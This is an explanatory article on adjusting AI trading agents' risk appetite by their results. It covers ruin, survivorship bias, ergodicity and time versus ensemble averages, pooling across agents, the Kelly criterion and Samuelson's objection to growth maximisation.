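# Tuning an AI agent's risk appetite by its results, and the danger of ruin

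## Risk appetite, ruin, and the ways results are used to adjust an agent

Some AI agents stake money, computing time, or another resource on uncertain outcomes. Such an agent starts with a bankroll, the amount it can stake and must not exhaust. Each round it chooses how much to stake, and the bankroll grows or shrinks. After a while, a developer or another program looks at the results and changes the agent, for example by rewriting its instructions, giving it more capital, or retraining it, and the agent continues with the next round.

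Most published examples trade shares or cryptocurrencies and run on a large language model. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 such systems. Judging by its entries, 13 use trading performance or a reward to adjust the agent's later behaviour, and only 6 of those 13 treat risk management as a core function. The sample is small and limited to the systems chosen for the survey, but within it, adjusting agents by their results is common and often comes with few means of limiting losses.

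An agent's risk appetite is how much variation in results, and how large a possible loss, it accepts for a higher expected gain. Outcome-driven tuning changes that appetite according to the gains and losses from the agent's past choices. The problem is that agents that took reckless bets and got lucky have the best records, while agents that took the same bets and went broke may have no record.

### Bets with the same average

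The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It leaves out a good deal, as Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, show with three bets:

- Toss a fair coin. Heads wins 10, tails loses 1.
- Toss a fair coin. Heads wins 1,000,010, tails loses 1,000,001.
- Draw one ball from a million. A single ball wins 5,499,999, and every other ball loses 1.

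All three have an expected value of 4.5. Hardly anyone would treat them as equivalent.

The lottery has positive skew, meaning frequent small losses and a rare large gain. Suppose instead that 999,999 balls pay 10 and one loses 5,499,990. The expected value is still 4.5, but the bet now has negative skew, with frequent small gains and rare large losses. An agent that draws from this urn a thousand times has a 99.9% chance of seeing only gains, at 10 a draw. Judged by that record, which doesn't include the large loss, it is doing more than twice as well as an agent that tosses the first coin.

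The second coin poses a different danger, because an agent with a bankroll of 1,000,001 has an even chance of losing all of it on the first toss. Ruin is a loss after which the agent cannot continue, usually because its bankroll has fallen to zero or below a set floor. Unlike other large losses, ruin also prevents the agent from playing any later rounds, including those with good bets.

Whether an agent can be ruined can depend on the floor, the balance below which it has to stop. Suppose an agent stakes its whole bankroll every round on a fair coin that adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes 40% of it on tails. Its bankroll never reaches exactly zero, because tails always leaves 60%. But five tails in a row turn $100 into $7.78, and if its broker requires $10 to keep an account open, the agent can't continue.

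Ruin also biases the evidence. Suppose 100 agents, each with 1,000,001, take the second coin toss once. A developer who later looks through the accounts still open finds about 50 agents, all with their money doubled. Judging the bet by these agents alone would be survivorship bias, the error of considering only the agents or runs that survive.

Research on trading agents mostly discusses this error in the shares that the agents trade, rather than in the selection of the agents themselves. A backtest, which replays historical prices to see how a strategy would have done, makes the strategy look better than it was if it leaves out companies that have since collapsed. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, count 48 of 80 systems as reporting some control for this. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, found no backtest that reconstructed which shares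 were available at the time or dealt with those that dropped out, among the 14 studies in their sample to which the question applied. The samples differ, and Xu and colleagues chose theirs by hand, so the two figures need not conflict. Neither figure counts the versions of an agent that lost money during development and never appeared in a results table.

### How to represent a risk attitude

Suppose an agent can choose between $40 for sure and a gamble with an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $50. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble because it considers only expected value. A risk-averse agent will give up some expected value for less variation, so it may take the $40. A risk-seeking agent would gamble even if the sure offer were somewhat above $50.

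The usual way to describe the cautious choice is to replace dollars with utility, a number for how much an amount counts in the agent's choices. A utility function with diminishing returns flattens out as the amounts rise, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, from whom the $40 example comes, use

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars.

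On this scale $0 has a utility of −1, $50 has −0.607 and $100 has −0.368. (Only the differences between utilities affect a choice, so it doesn't matter that they are negative.) The first $50 adds 0.39 and the second adds 0.24. The gamble's expected utility is −0.684, halfway between −1 and −0.368. The sure $40 has a higher utility, −0.670, so the agent takes it.

The gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the agent values as much as the gamble, is about $38. The further this sum falls below the gamble's expected value, the more risk-averse the agent is. This agent is still willing to take risks, and would choose a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

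The constant 0.01 in the formula sets how cautious the agent is. If it is changed to 0.001, the certainty equivalent rises to nearly $49, so the agent turns down the $40 and gambles. One can think of tuning an agent by its results as raising or lowering this constant, even in systems that contain no such number.

A developer can make an agent risk-averse in this way and still leave it with a rule that can ruin it when its bankroll is small. When the agent with the constant of 0.01 is offered the coin that adds 50% or takes 40%, it refuses to stake $100, because the certainty equivalent of that bet is a loss of about $4.80. It accepts a stake of $10, and the stake with the highest expected utility is about $25. Under this utility function, the best stake doesn't depend on how much money the agent has, so it stakes about $25 whether it has $10,000 or $30. Kelly betting instead ties the stake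 to the size of the bankroll.

Clatterbuck and colleagues don't favour putting risk aversion into the utility function. Two people may value an outcome equally and still differ over whether to gamble for it, and a single utility curve doesn't show that difference. They also note that some common patterns of human choice can't be explained by any assignment of utilities to amounts of money. One alternative they describe leaves utilities unchanged and gives less weight to better outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst case. The even chance of $100 then counts as 0.25 × $100 = $25, and the agent again takes the $40.

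Both descriptions fit that choice, and often choices alone can't distinguish them. The certainty equivalent is useful for adjusting an agent because a tester can measure it from the agent's behavior without deciding which description is right.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured the risk appetite of a range of language models. In one experiment, the models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 was an exception.

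An agent has a risk attitude before anyone tunes it, and that attitude can shift with the size of the bet. In gambles for money, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of expected value for certainty when the expected value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at $10 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed near neutral throughout. Testing an agent with a small account therefore doesn't show how it will behave with a large one.

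Mikaelson and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt barely changed the models' caution when the scenario attached an explicit consequence to the low outcome (a bank is seized, a bridge closes), but changed it several times as much when the low outcome was just a smaller number. This rests on a few matched cases, but it suggests that telling an agent what level of loss means ruin may produce steadier caution than leaving it to infer that level. These results all come from hypothetical choices, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such answers may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

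### Three ways of using results

A developer can use a record of gains and losses in three ways, each of which changes something different: selecting among agents, letting the agent learn from its own record, or retraining it.

Selection keeps, funds or copies the agents that did best. *ContestTrade* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for trading Chinese shares that runs several language-model agents side by side. The system predicts each agent's Sharpe ratio (roughly, return divided by its variability), largely from recent performance. It then allocates capital in proportion to the predicted ratios and gives nothing to agents whose ratio is zero or negative. The system as a whole can become bolder without any agent changing its risk appetite, because capital moves to the agents that were bold at the right time.

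Developers also select risk settings by hand, based on results. The trading agent in *FinMem* (2023) comes with alternative risk profiles, and Xu and colleagues report that its developers chose the setting with the highest cumulative return during testing. Selection can be less obvious in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Xia and colleagues describe it as a way to pass on historically successful strategies. If someone picked the examples because they made money, this is also selection by results.

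An agent that learns from its own record keeps the same model weights but works from changed text. As Hua and colleagues describe it, FinCon turns changes in profit and loss into written investment beliefs and sends them as feedback to the agents whose views need revising. FinMem stores past outcomes in a memory that the agent consults later. In *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a second model periodically reads the trading agent's results and rewrites the agent's prompt. A developer can read these changes and undo them with a copy of the old text.

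Retraining changes the model's weights. The developer computes a reward from the results, and the training procedure makes choices that led to higher reward more likely. Hua and colleagues give the example of *FLAG-TRADER* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to trade by reinforcement learning. The reward may be plain profit or a measure that accounts for variability, and *FinWorld* (2025), a platform for financial AI, allows either. Nobody can read a risk setting from the trained weights, so the only way to learn how retraining affected the agent's risk appetite is to test its choices.

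Real systems combine these methods. Hua and colleagues, for example, list QuantAgents as using memory, reflection, performance feedback and rewards together, which makes it harder to tell which of them changed the agent's risk appetite.

### Deliberate changes and side effects

Developers sometimes train an agent towards a numerical target for risk appetite, which gives them a number to check the agent against. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards two degrees of risk aversion. For the more cautious one, the target coefficient was 0.0045 and the measured coefficient after training was 0.00456. Dhoot and colleagues also train towards a stated target, following a proposal that risk-averse AIs would be easier to make deals with.

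Rewarding results supplies no such number. Suppose two agents with $100 each bet on the coin that adds 50% to the stake or takes 40% of it. One stakes a tenth of its bankroll each round and the other stakes everything. After three heads, the cautious agent has about $116 and the bold one has $337.50, so a process that rewards the final bankroll pushes towards boldness. After three tails, they have about $88 and $21.60, so the same process pushes towards caution. Three tosses of the same coin can therefore change an agent's risk appetite in either direction, without anyone deciding that it should be bolder or more careful.

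Training that involves no bets might also shift an agent's risk appetite. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes the effect of ordinary post-training, such as learning from human ratings of answers, as underexplored. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may be why some models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, though they think the models could equally be reproducing a human pattern from their training data. Either way, a developer who measures risk appetite only after tuning on results can't tell how much of it came from that tuning.

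Either a deliberate target or a side effect can leave an agent at a sensible level of risk or a bad one. The agent's owner needs to know under what conditions adjusting it by its results leaves it at a level of risk it can survive. To define survival precisely, the owner has to name a minimum bankroll, a number of rounds, and the largest chance they will accept of falling below that minimum within those rounds.

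## Deciding whether to judge by many agents at once or by one agent over time

Results can be averaged across many agents at one moment (the ensemble average) or across many rounds for one agent (the time average). For some bets, the two averages differ even with plenty of data, and tuning that raises the ensemble average can then leave almost every individual agent poorer.

### One coin, two averages

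The coin that adds 50% or takes 40% is the main example that Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, uses to show this. Suppose an agent has $100 and stakes everything each round. After two rounds there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Tosses | Bankroll |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | $225 |
| heads, tails | $90 |
| tails, heads | $90 |
| tails, tails | $36 |

The average of the four is $110.25, or 5% growth a round. Yet three agents out of four have lost money.

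The 5% comes from averaging the two multipliers: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. The toss doesn't depend on the bankroll, so each round multiplies the expected bankroll by 1.05. After n rounds it is $100 × 1.05ⁿ.

For the time average, follow a single agent. In a long run, about half its tosses come up heads. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply the bankroll by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That takes two rounds, so the multiplier per round is the square root of 0.9, or 0.949, and a typical agent shrinks by about 5% a round. The growth rate, which is the average change per round in the logarithm of the bankroll, is

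½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053.

Undoing a 40% loss takes a 67% gain, and heads only adds 50%.

An agent needs heads on about 56% of its tosses to come out ahead. That often happens in a short run, and half of all agents are ahead after three rounds. The chance of being ahead falls to about 14% after 100 rounds and about 1 in 7,000 after 1,000 rounds.

Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and bet everything they had on each of 100 coin tosses. Most of them (86%) lost money, and the median person finished with $0.52. The mean was $22,303, well above the theoretical $13,150, because one person got 71 heads and finished with 53% of all the money. Without that person, the mean would have been about $10,500.

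This is typical of the bet. More than half of the theoretical average of $13,150 comes from runs with 71 heads or more, and only about one run in 62,000 has that many. A developer who tests an all-in agent a few hundred times will almost certainly miss those runs and see an average far below the theoretical one.

### What makes a reward ergodic

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give a definition for agents that learn from rewards. Write rₜ(i) for the reward that agent i receives in round t. The reward process is ergodic if, for every round t and every agent i,

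lim (N→∞) (1/N) Σⱼ rₜ(j) = lim (T→∞) (1/T) Σₛ rₛ(i),

where j runs over N agents and s runs over T rounds. The left side is the average over endlessly many agents in one round, and the right side is the average over endlessly many rounds for one agent. (Strictly, the two have to match with probability one. A looser version ignores differences that come from the starting position and fade with time.) If the two sides differ, the process is non-ergodic.

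If the reward for the all-in coin is the dollars gained in a round, the average reward across agents is $5 in the first round and grows by 5% every round after that. A single agent's bankroll dwindles towards nothing, so its gains and losses add up to a loss of about $100, and its average reward per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The dollar rewards are therefore non-ergodic. But the change in the logarithm of the bankroll averages −0.053 both across agents and along one agent's run, so a developer can estimate it from either kind of record.

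Collins also ran a version with fixed stakes, in which heads adds $50 and tails takes $40, whatever the bankroll. Each toss is worth $5 on average both across people and over time, so this game is ergodic. After 100 tosses, the mean was $602, the median was $600, and 87% of people were ahead.

However, 5,433 of those 10,000 people fell to zero or below at some point, and the simulation let them carry on with negative money. If an agent has to stop when its account is empty, more than half of the agents in this apparently safe game don't finish.

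### A loss that ends the process

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but is crowded, and each trip carries a 1% chance that a passer-by permanently wrecks the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, and the safe route earns 80. But only about 37% of robots (0.99¹⁰⁰) would survive 100 direct trips.

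Nothing compounds here. A robot that has made fifty deliveries earns no more on the next trip than a new one does. The 89 points mislead because they describe a trip by a robot that is still there to make it. To compare the routes over many trips, one has to enter a zero for every trip that a destroyed robot doesn't make:

| Number of trips | Average total, direct route | Total, safe route |
|---|---|---|
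| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |

The safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onward. The direct route is faster, so a robot that sets off again immediately can make twice as many trips on it in the same time. If the routes are compared by time, the safe route is ahead after about 1,900 steps. The ensemble average therefore gives a sensible answer here, as long as it covers the robot's whole period of work and includes the robots that stopped.

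That repair doesn't work for the coin. After one round, 23 rounds or 1,000, an all-in agent that starts with $100 has a higher expected bankroll than one that refuses to bet, and the gap keeps widening. The average rises even though it includes the agents down to their last cent, because a few agents have so much. A developer who cares about the typical agent has to average something other than dollars, such as the logarithm of each bankroll.

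An agent can face both dangers at once. The all-in agent's bankroll compounds, and if a broker closes the account at $10, a bad run also ends the game. Averaging logarithms accounts for the compounding, but a calculation that leaves out the $10 floor will count recoveries from $8 that the broker would never have allowed.

Baumann and colleagues point out another case, in which the developer doesn't know where the agent will operate. The robot may go to a small town or a big city, and its risk of destruction differs between them. Training it on the average of the two may produce a policy that is wrong in both places. Something similar can happen when other agents in the same environment are also learning, because the rewards for a given policy change as they adapt.

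### Should an agent maximise its growth rate?

Peters argues that the time average should guide choices like this one. Early probability theorists judged a bet by its expected change in money, which would mean everyone should bet all their money on the coin. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the expected change in utility instead, and suggested measuring the utility of money by its logarithm. The expected change in the logarithm is about −0.05, so a person with this utility would refuse the bet.

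Peters accepts that calculation but explains it differently. Bernoulli attributed the refusal to how people value money, while Peters thinks the logarithm belongs there because the bankroll compounds. A person lives through only one sequence of tosses and can't draw on the winnings from other possible sequences. Peters therefore argues that they should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth, which means averaging logarithms when wealth compounds and averaging dollars when each round adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Someone who follows this rule will look timid with the compounding coin and bold with the fixed-stake one, even though their attitude hasn't changed. People now call this approach ergodicity economics.

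Many economists disagree, some strongly. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is only a way of ranking probability distributions. It applies equally to one person making one choice, and it doesn't require that anyone receive the average, that anyone have copies in other universes, or that time averages and ensemble averages agree.

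Nor does expected utility recommend the all-in coin in general. It depends on the utility function:

| Utility of money | What the all-in bet on $100 is worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to dollars | $105 | accept |
| square root of dollars | $99.93 | refuse, barely |
| logarithm of dollars | $94.87 | refuse |

The economist Roger Farmer makes the same point in *The Peters Paradox*: a person with logarithmic utility already turns down Peters's bets.

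Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard investment problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one that returns μ − r more on average, with variance σ². The growth-rate rule puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. A common family of utility functions gives (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's risk aversion. For this problem, the growth-rate rule is therefore equivalent to one particular risk appetite, γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. With an extra return of 4% and a variance of 0.04, both put everything into the risky asset, while an investor with γ = 2 puts in half and one with γ = 4 puts in a quarter.

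Whether everyone should want that setting is a separate matter, and Doctor and colleagues offer a counterexample. Start with $10,000 and play three rounds of one of these:

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, for certain. It leaves a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. It leaves $10 million with a probability of more than 99.9%.

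Almost everyone would choose process B, even though process A has the higher growth rate. In powers of ten, A averages −3 a round and B about −19.

A defender of the growth rate can answer that it describes long runs, and three rounds isn't one. Someone who kept playing B would meet the disaster about once in 10,000 rounds, and it would wipe out far more than all the gains in between. That's true, but Doctor and colleagues note that one can build a similar example for any finite number of rounds, and every real agent plays a finite number. They seem to be right about this. The growth rate is a good guide when the agent will play long enough to meet its rare outcomes several times, and it can be a terrible one when it won't. (The example counts equally against treating logarithmic utility as compulsory, since a person with that utility would also choose A.)

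A related dispute concerns how much uncertainty is left after many rounds. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) argue that ergodicity economics is the old idea of growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) object that Ford and Kay wrongly take ergodicity economics to apply only once the uncertainty has gone.

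After 100 all-in rounds with the coin, the growth per round is fairly predictable, at −0.053 give or take 0.046. But small differences in growth compound, so an agent one standard deviation luckier than typical ends up with nearly 100 times as much money. An owner who knows the growth rate well therefore still can't predict the agent's final wealth closely, and can reasonably care about the spread.

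Owners may also want something other than growth. Doctor and colleagues mention that people spend money along the way and try to avoid large temporary falls in income. Toda describes a simple three-period problem with earnings, spending and saving. Standard economics can solve it once someone specifies the preferences, but Toda doubts that maximising the growth rate can. Toda also calls ergodicity economics unfalsifiable, which is harder to defend because the investment rule above is a testable prediction, as Toda acknowledges.

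*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest evidence on Peters's side. In the experiment, 58 people each played two sessions for real money. Outcomes added or removed fixed numbers of points in one session and multiplied the player's current total in the other. Skjold and colleagues then estimated each person's risk aversion in each session, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is logarithmic. Growth-rate maximisers should score 0 in the adding session and 1 in the multiplying session, while people with one fixed utility function should score the same in both. The results favoured the growth-rate prediction by more than the preregistered threshold. In an earlier draft, which Collins discusses, the central estimates were about 0.1 for the adding session and 1 for the multiplying session.

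This is a strong result about how people adapt, but as Skjold and colleagues say, it counts only against one reading of expected utility, in which a person applies a stable utility function to the points in the game. Doctor and colleagues had objected to an earlier experiment of this kind, with 18 participants, because only the final payout mattered to the players, so an analysis should apply utility to that payout and not to each round separately. Collins adds that the players seem to have ignored their money outside the game, which takes some psychology to explain. How people choose also doesn't settle what the owner of an AI agent should want from it.

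A developer can get quite far without picking a side. Both sides agree that if an agent keeps betting everything on the coin, its bankroll will almost surely dwindle, however large the expected value. An owner who would mind that shouldn't tune the agent to maximise expected money. Peters would say that tuning it that way uses the wrong average, and Doctor and colleagues could say that it assumes a utility function the owner doesn't have, but the correction to the agent is much the same.

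For one compounding bankroll, a long horizon and no withdrawals, the growth rate is a reasonable default on either view. It's also a reason to bet less, not necessarily to stop betting: Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, show that the best stake for the coin is a quarter of the bankroll, which grows at about 0.6% a round. An owner who wants a smoother ride, or who needs a certain sum by a certain date, has to say so, because the growth rate doesn't contain that information. (Paul Samuelson objected to growth as a universal goal decades before Peters.)

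### When the ensemble average is the right guide

Peters notes that the expected value of a compounding bankroll corresponds to something real when many parties pool their money and share it. An individual agent can't pool money with imaginary copies of itself, but a developer who runs many agents can pool theirs.

Suppose two agents each go all-in on separate coins, then put their money together and split it equally before the next round. Two heads multiply the pool by 1.5, one head and one tail multiply it by 1.05, and two tails multiply it by 0.6. The growth rate is

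¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.002,

so the two sharers shrink by only about 0.2% a round. A third agent is enough to make the pool grow:

| Agents sharing equally | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| no limit | +5.0% |

Sharing makes each agent's bankroll grow faster because it reduces the ups and downs, which slow compound growth. The coin and the expected bankroll per agent stay the same. With enough sharers, each agent's growth rate gets close to the ensemble average of 5%.

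Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, work this out for quantities that grow continuously with random noise. On its own, each party grows at μ − σ²/2, where μ is the growth rate of the ensemble average and σ² measures the size of the fluctuations. If N parties with independent fluctuations share equally, each grows at μ − σ²/(2N). Peters and Adamou offer this as a reason for cooperation in nature, but they also discuss a weakness, which is that after a good round the luckier party can raise its own expected value by leaving with its winnings. A developer who controls all the accounts avoids this problem because they can move the money themselves.

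But the developer has to move money between the accounts, not just own them all. In Collins's simulation, the 10,000 people kept their own winnings, and by round 100 one of them had more than half the money. From then on, the total depended mostly on one person's tosses, and a few tails would have wiped out most of it. After 1,000 rounds, we should expect only one or two of the 10,000 people to be ahead and nearly all of the initial $1 million to be gone.

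Independence between the parties' fluctuations matters just as much. If any two parties' fluctuations have correlation ρ, Peters and Adamou find that adding more and more parties raises the growth rate only to μ − ρσ²/2. At ρ = 1, sharing achieves nothing, since the group grows no faster than a single individual.

If a thousand copies of one model all stake everything on the same toss, their pooled money goes up by 50% or down by 40%, exactly as a single agent's bankroll would. Copies with the same weights and instructions, given the same market data, may well choose the same trades, so a developer shouldn't assume that many accounts mean many separate bets.

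Partial overlap between bets also reduces growth a lot. Suppose a very large group of copies shares equally after every round, but in some rounds they all bet on the same toss. The pool's growth rate is +0.049 in rounds with separate tosses and averages −0.053 in rounds with a common toss. Once common tosses make up about 48% of rounds, the pool stops growing.

Collins shows the same contrast with a population of animals, in which a coin toss decides whether a parent has an average of 1.5 or 0.6 offspring. The population grows by about 5% a generation if each parent has its own toss, but eventually dies out if all parents share the same toss. Even with separate tosses, the starting group can be too small. When Collins started with a single gambling animal, its line failed to spread in about 70% of simulations.

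In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Steiner, Robson and Samuelson generalise this result. They show that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising utility when each party faces its own risk, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when all face the same risk. So the right average depends, in a way, on the risk as much as on the agent.

When a loss destroys an agent, a group can share that loss by replacing the agent. A company that runs many delivery robots can therefore treat a destroyed robot as a cost. The direct route earns 9.1 points more per trip and destroys one robot per hundred trips, so it's worth using if a new robot costs less than 910 points. A company with only one robot and no money for another should consider how long that robot will last.

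### The test to apply

Before judging an agent by any average, its owner can ask:

1. **Do results compound?** They do if the agent's next gain or loss depends on how much it has now. In that case, divide each round's closing bankroll by its opening bankroll and average the logarithms. An agent that gets a fresh $50 to spend every morning doesn't compound, and its average daily profit is a fair measure.

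2. **Can a loss end the process?** If so, follow every agent that started for as many rounds as the owner cares about, and enter zero gains for the rounds after an agent stops. Apply any floor, such as a broker's minimum balance, at the point where the agent would really have had to stop.

3. **Are the losses independent, and does someone actually share them?** The ensemble average is only a safe guide to a compounding bankroll if both are true. The agents' records give a way to check the first part. For each round, average the multipliers of all the agents, take the logarithm, and then average over the rounds. This gives the growth rate they would have had by sharing equally. If it's hardly better than the average growth rate of the agents on their own, and their bankrolls do swing from round to round, the agents are mostly making the same bet, and the owner should judge them as one agent.

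## Choosing how much to stake

If an agent stakes its whole bankroll on the coin, the bankroll shrinks by about 5% a round, but it grows if the agent stakes a quarter of it. A quarter is the stake given by the Kelly criterion, the rule of staking the fraction of the bankroll that gives the highest growth rate. To apply the rule, an agent has to know what the bet pays and how likely it is to win. Most of the trouble with the rule arises because agents rarely know their chance of winning very well.

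### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Take a bet at even odds, where a win pays as much as the agent staked and a loss takes the stake. The agent wins with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and stakes the same fraction f of its current bankroll every round. Each win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in any order, an initial bankroll V₀ has become

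V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Over a long run, the shares of wins and losses approach p and q, so the growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

At the maximum the slope is zero, which means p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f). Solving this gives f = p − q.

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, considers a bet with a 53% chance of winning. The Kelly fraction is 0.53 − 0.47, or 6% of the bankroll, and at that stake the bankroll takes about 385 rounds to double. At stakes above about 12%, the bankroll shrinks towards zero.

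Other bets need a slightly longer formula. If each dollar staked gains b dollars on a win and loses a dollars on a loss, the same steps give

f = (pb − qa) / (ab).

The numerator is the agent's edge, its expected gain per dollar staked. For the coin, the edge is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, and ab is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the Kelly fraction is 0.05 / 0.2 = 25%. An agent with $100 stakes $25 on the toss and either gains $12.50 or loses $10.

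| Stake fraction | Expected gain per round | Long-run growth per round | Median bankroll after 100 rounds, from $100 | Mean bankroll after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.63% | +0.47% | $159 | $186 |
| 25% | 1.25% | +0.62% | $186 | $346 |
| 37.5% | 1.88% | +0.47% | $159 | $641 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | $100 | $1,181 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | $15 | $3,970 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

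Every stake in the table has a positive expected gain, but the bottom two lose money in the long run. One head and one tail together multiply the bankroll by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f), which is 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f². The gain (0.1f) grows in proportion to the stake, but the loss from the ups and downs (0.2f²) grows with its square, and the two cancel at f = 50%. Overbetting, which means staking more than the Kelly fraction, slows growth up to that point and loses money in the long run beyond it.

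The fraction applies to the total staked on the same outcome. If two copies of an agent share a bankroll and each stakes a quarter of it on the same toss, together they stake half and growth is zero. Four copies shrink the bankroll by 5% a round, although each one followed the rule. Independent bets are much less of a problem. By Thorp's formula for two simultaneous, independent bets at even odds, an agent with a 60% chance of winning each should stake 19.2% on each, slightly less than the 20% it would stake on a single bet.

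### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly came to the rule from telecommunications in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and will double the money with each game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still maximises the expected bankroll, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually.

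Kelly showed that the highest growth rate any stake can achieve, measured in doublings per bet, equals the rate at which the wire carries information. A wire that is right 53% of the time carries about 0.0026 bits per game, which is where Thorp's 385 rounds come from. Kelly also showed that a gambler who stakes the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

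Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* compared the Kelly rule with strategies that change the stake in response to past results. Unless a rival's stakes approach the Kelly stakes in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's bankroll to the rival's grows without limit. The Kelly bettor also has the shortest expected time to reach a very large target.

These results apply to an agent that knows the odds, can divide its money as finely as it likes, and makes a long series of independent bets. With a minimum bet, an agent can go broke in the ordinary sense, though Thorp considers the chance negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting bankroll.

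The results also assume that winnings stay in the bankroll, so they don't cover Kelly's example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings.

A stake with a higher growth rate can take a very long series of bets to pull ahead. After 100 tosses of the coin, an agent staking 25% is ahead of one staking 12.5% on the same tosses in about 62% of runs. It takes about 5,200 tosses to reach 98%. The wait is longer when the edge is small. Thorp compares staking 2%, the Kelly fraction, with staking 1% on a bet with a 51% chance of winning. After 10,000 bets, the Kelly bettor still has only about a 69% chance of being ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion about risky business ventures and undiversified speculation.

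A deadline can also change the best stake. For the same 51% bet, suppose the owner wants the bankroll to be at least double its starting size after 10,000 bets. Thorp reports that staking 1.17% of the bankroll on each bet gives a 79% chance of reaching this goal, while the Kelly stake of 2% gives a 74% chance.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), argued that this remains true however long the game is. The Kelly stake isn't necessarily best for everyone, or even close to best, even though a Kelly bettor in a long game is virtually certain to end up richer than someone who follows a different rule.

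In letters to the finance professor William Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors. The utility of a bankroll w is −1/w for Harriet, ln w for Dick and √w for Tom. When betting on the coin, Harriet should stake about 12.5% of her bankroll, Dick 25% and Tom 50%. None of these stakes depends on how many rounds remain.

Tom's bankroll therefore has a growth rate of zero, but he still prefers this stake to the Kelly stake. He values a hundred rounds at 50% as much as a certain $346, and a hundred rounds at the Kelly stake as much as a certain $254. The gap widens with more rounds, so playing longer would not change his preference.

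Samuelson accepted that Dick would very probably finish ahead. In the opening sentence of *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he concedes that the Kelly bettor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He objected that winning this race isn't what most people want from their money.

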